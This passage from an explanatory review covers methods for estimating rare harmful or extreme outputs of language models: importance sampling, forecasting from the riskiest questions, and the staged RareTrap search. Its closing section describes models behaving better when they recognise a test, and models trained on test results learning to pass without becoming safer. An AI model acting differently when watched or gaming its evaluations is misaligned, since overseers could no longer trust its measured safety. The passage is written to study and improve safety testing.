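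| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that single-answer testing hides more risk in more capable models. Such testing did miss a larger share of the stronger models' failures, but those models also failed less often overall. The failures it missed rose from 15 points to 25 between Phi-2 and Mistral 7B and then stayed almost level, so most of the later rise in the share comes from a fall in the failures it caught. The paper's captions describe the results as simulated, although the text presents them as experiments, so they are better read as an illustration of how a test can mislead than as measurements.

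Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models, first taking each model's most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers per request. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. For every model, including the weakest, testing a single answer missed most of the requests that drew a harmful answer in the larger sample. The ranking of models could also change with the number of answers sampled. Llama 3.1 8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5 7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

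These studies measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, which is different from neglecting a rare loss. But the same sampling problem would affect a test of whether an agent skips a backup once in 1,000 attempts.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

Ten thousand answers per question is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer and q(x) is the altered model's.

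If the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in ten, 500 samples from the altered model will contain about 50 harmful answers. If each is given a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But it requires access to the model's internals and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

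Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest questions in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p of a bad answer to each question. They found that the highest p rises with the number of questions, and that its −ln(p) shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase.

For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many questions, −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 questions, so the riskiest of those should have a chance of about 1.7%. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor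 of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs no access to a model's internals. Their program turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, with the help of a small language model. This defines a population of prompts that other researchers can draw from too. The program then works towards extreme behaviour in stages:

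1. It sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and scores how extreme each response is.
2. It keeps the most extreme tenth and makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts.
3. It accepts a changed prompt only if the response is still above the cut-off, until it has 1,000 prompts again.
4. It repeats the last two steps with higher cut-offs until it reaches the target.

The target for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a tenth of the remaining prompts passed each one, and about a third of the last group reached the target. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in the same number.

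Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude. They measured only overlong and repetitive responses, which waste money but are not catastrophic. On the same population of prompts, the open models' chance of giving an overlong response ranged from 0.13% to 100%. GPT-5.4's was 1.3%, but it ran at a different reasoning setting from Claude, so their results can't be used to rank the two companies' models. In four comparisons with direct sampling, RareTrap's average estimates fell within the margin of error.

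The estimates are for strings of random word fragments, which look little like real requests, so they are not failure rates in normal use. Using a different small model to build the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees. Researchers could probably adapt it to betting by scoring the share of an agent's money that it stakes and raising the cut-off from 10% to 90%. It would be harder to adapt to database deletion, which may have no intermediate stages.

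### Why good results could still mislead

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. A model that fails once in 1,000 real tasks, but never in a test it recognises, will have a measured failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if it recognises 90% of tests. If it recognises them all, even 30,000 runs without a failure will provide no evidence about how it behaves outside tests. Joshi and colleagues suggest comparing prompts that say a safety team is watching with prompts that promise no one will see the answer. A difference in behaviour would be a warning sign, but finding none would offer only limited reassurance, since a capable model might recognise both as tests.

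Invented disasters may also differ from real ones in ways that affect a model's behaviour. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly alter a model's failure rate. For Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If small changes in wording can have such a large effect, a staged database accident may be a poor guide to a real one. Researchers could check this by staging several unrelated kinds of accident. If an agent's precautions with databases did not predict its precautions with payments, they would have little reason to expect either result to predict its behaviour in real use.

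Questions about capability are harder still to answer, because more capable models also tend to be newer and to have been trained differently. Merrill and colleagues adjusted for the company behind each model, but that does not fully separate the effect of capability from those of age and training. A better experiment would train several sizes of one model on the same data, then give versions of each size different amounts of reinforcement learning, so that size and optimisation pressure vary independently. Few organisations could afford to do this with the largest models, and results from small models might not apply to them.

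Finally, a test stops being independent once developers use it to choose a model. Suppose 100 versions all fail 1% of the time. There is a 48% chance that at least one of them completes 500 runs without a failure, and developers using the rule of three would then wrongly put its failure rate below 0.6%. A fresh set of 500 runs would almost certainly expose the mistake, because that version has less than a 1% chance of passing again. Fresh runs aren't enough if developers have also trained the model on the results, since it may have learned to pass this kind of test without becoming safer. They would then need a different kind of test, with results they don't use for training or selection.
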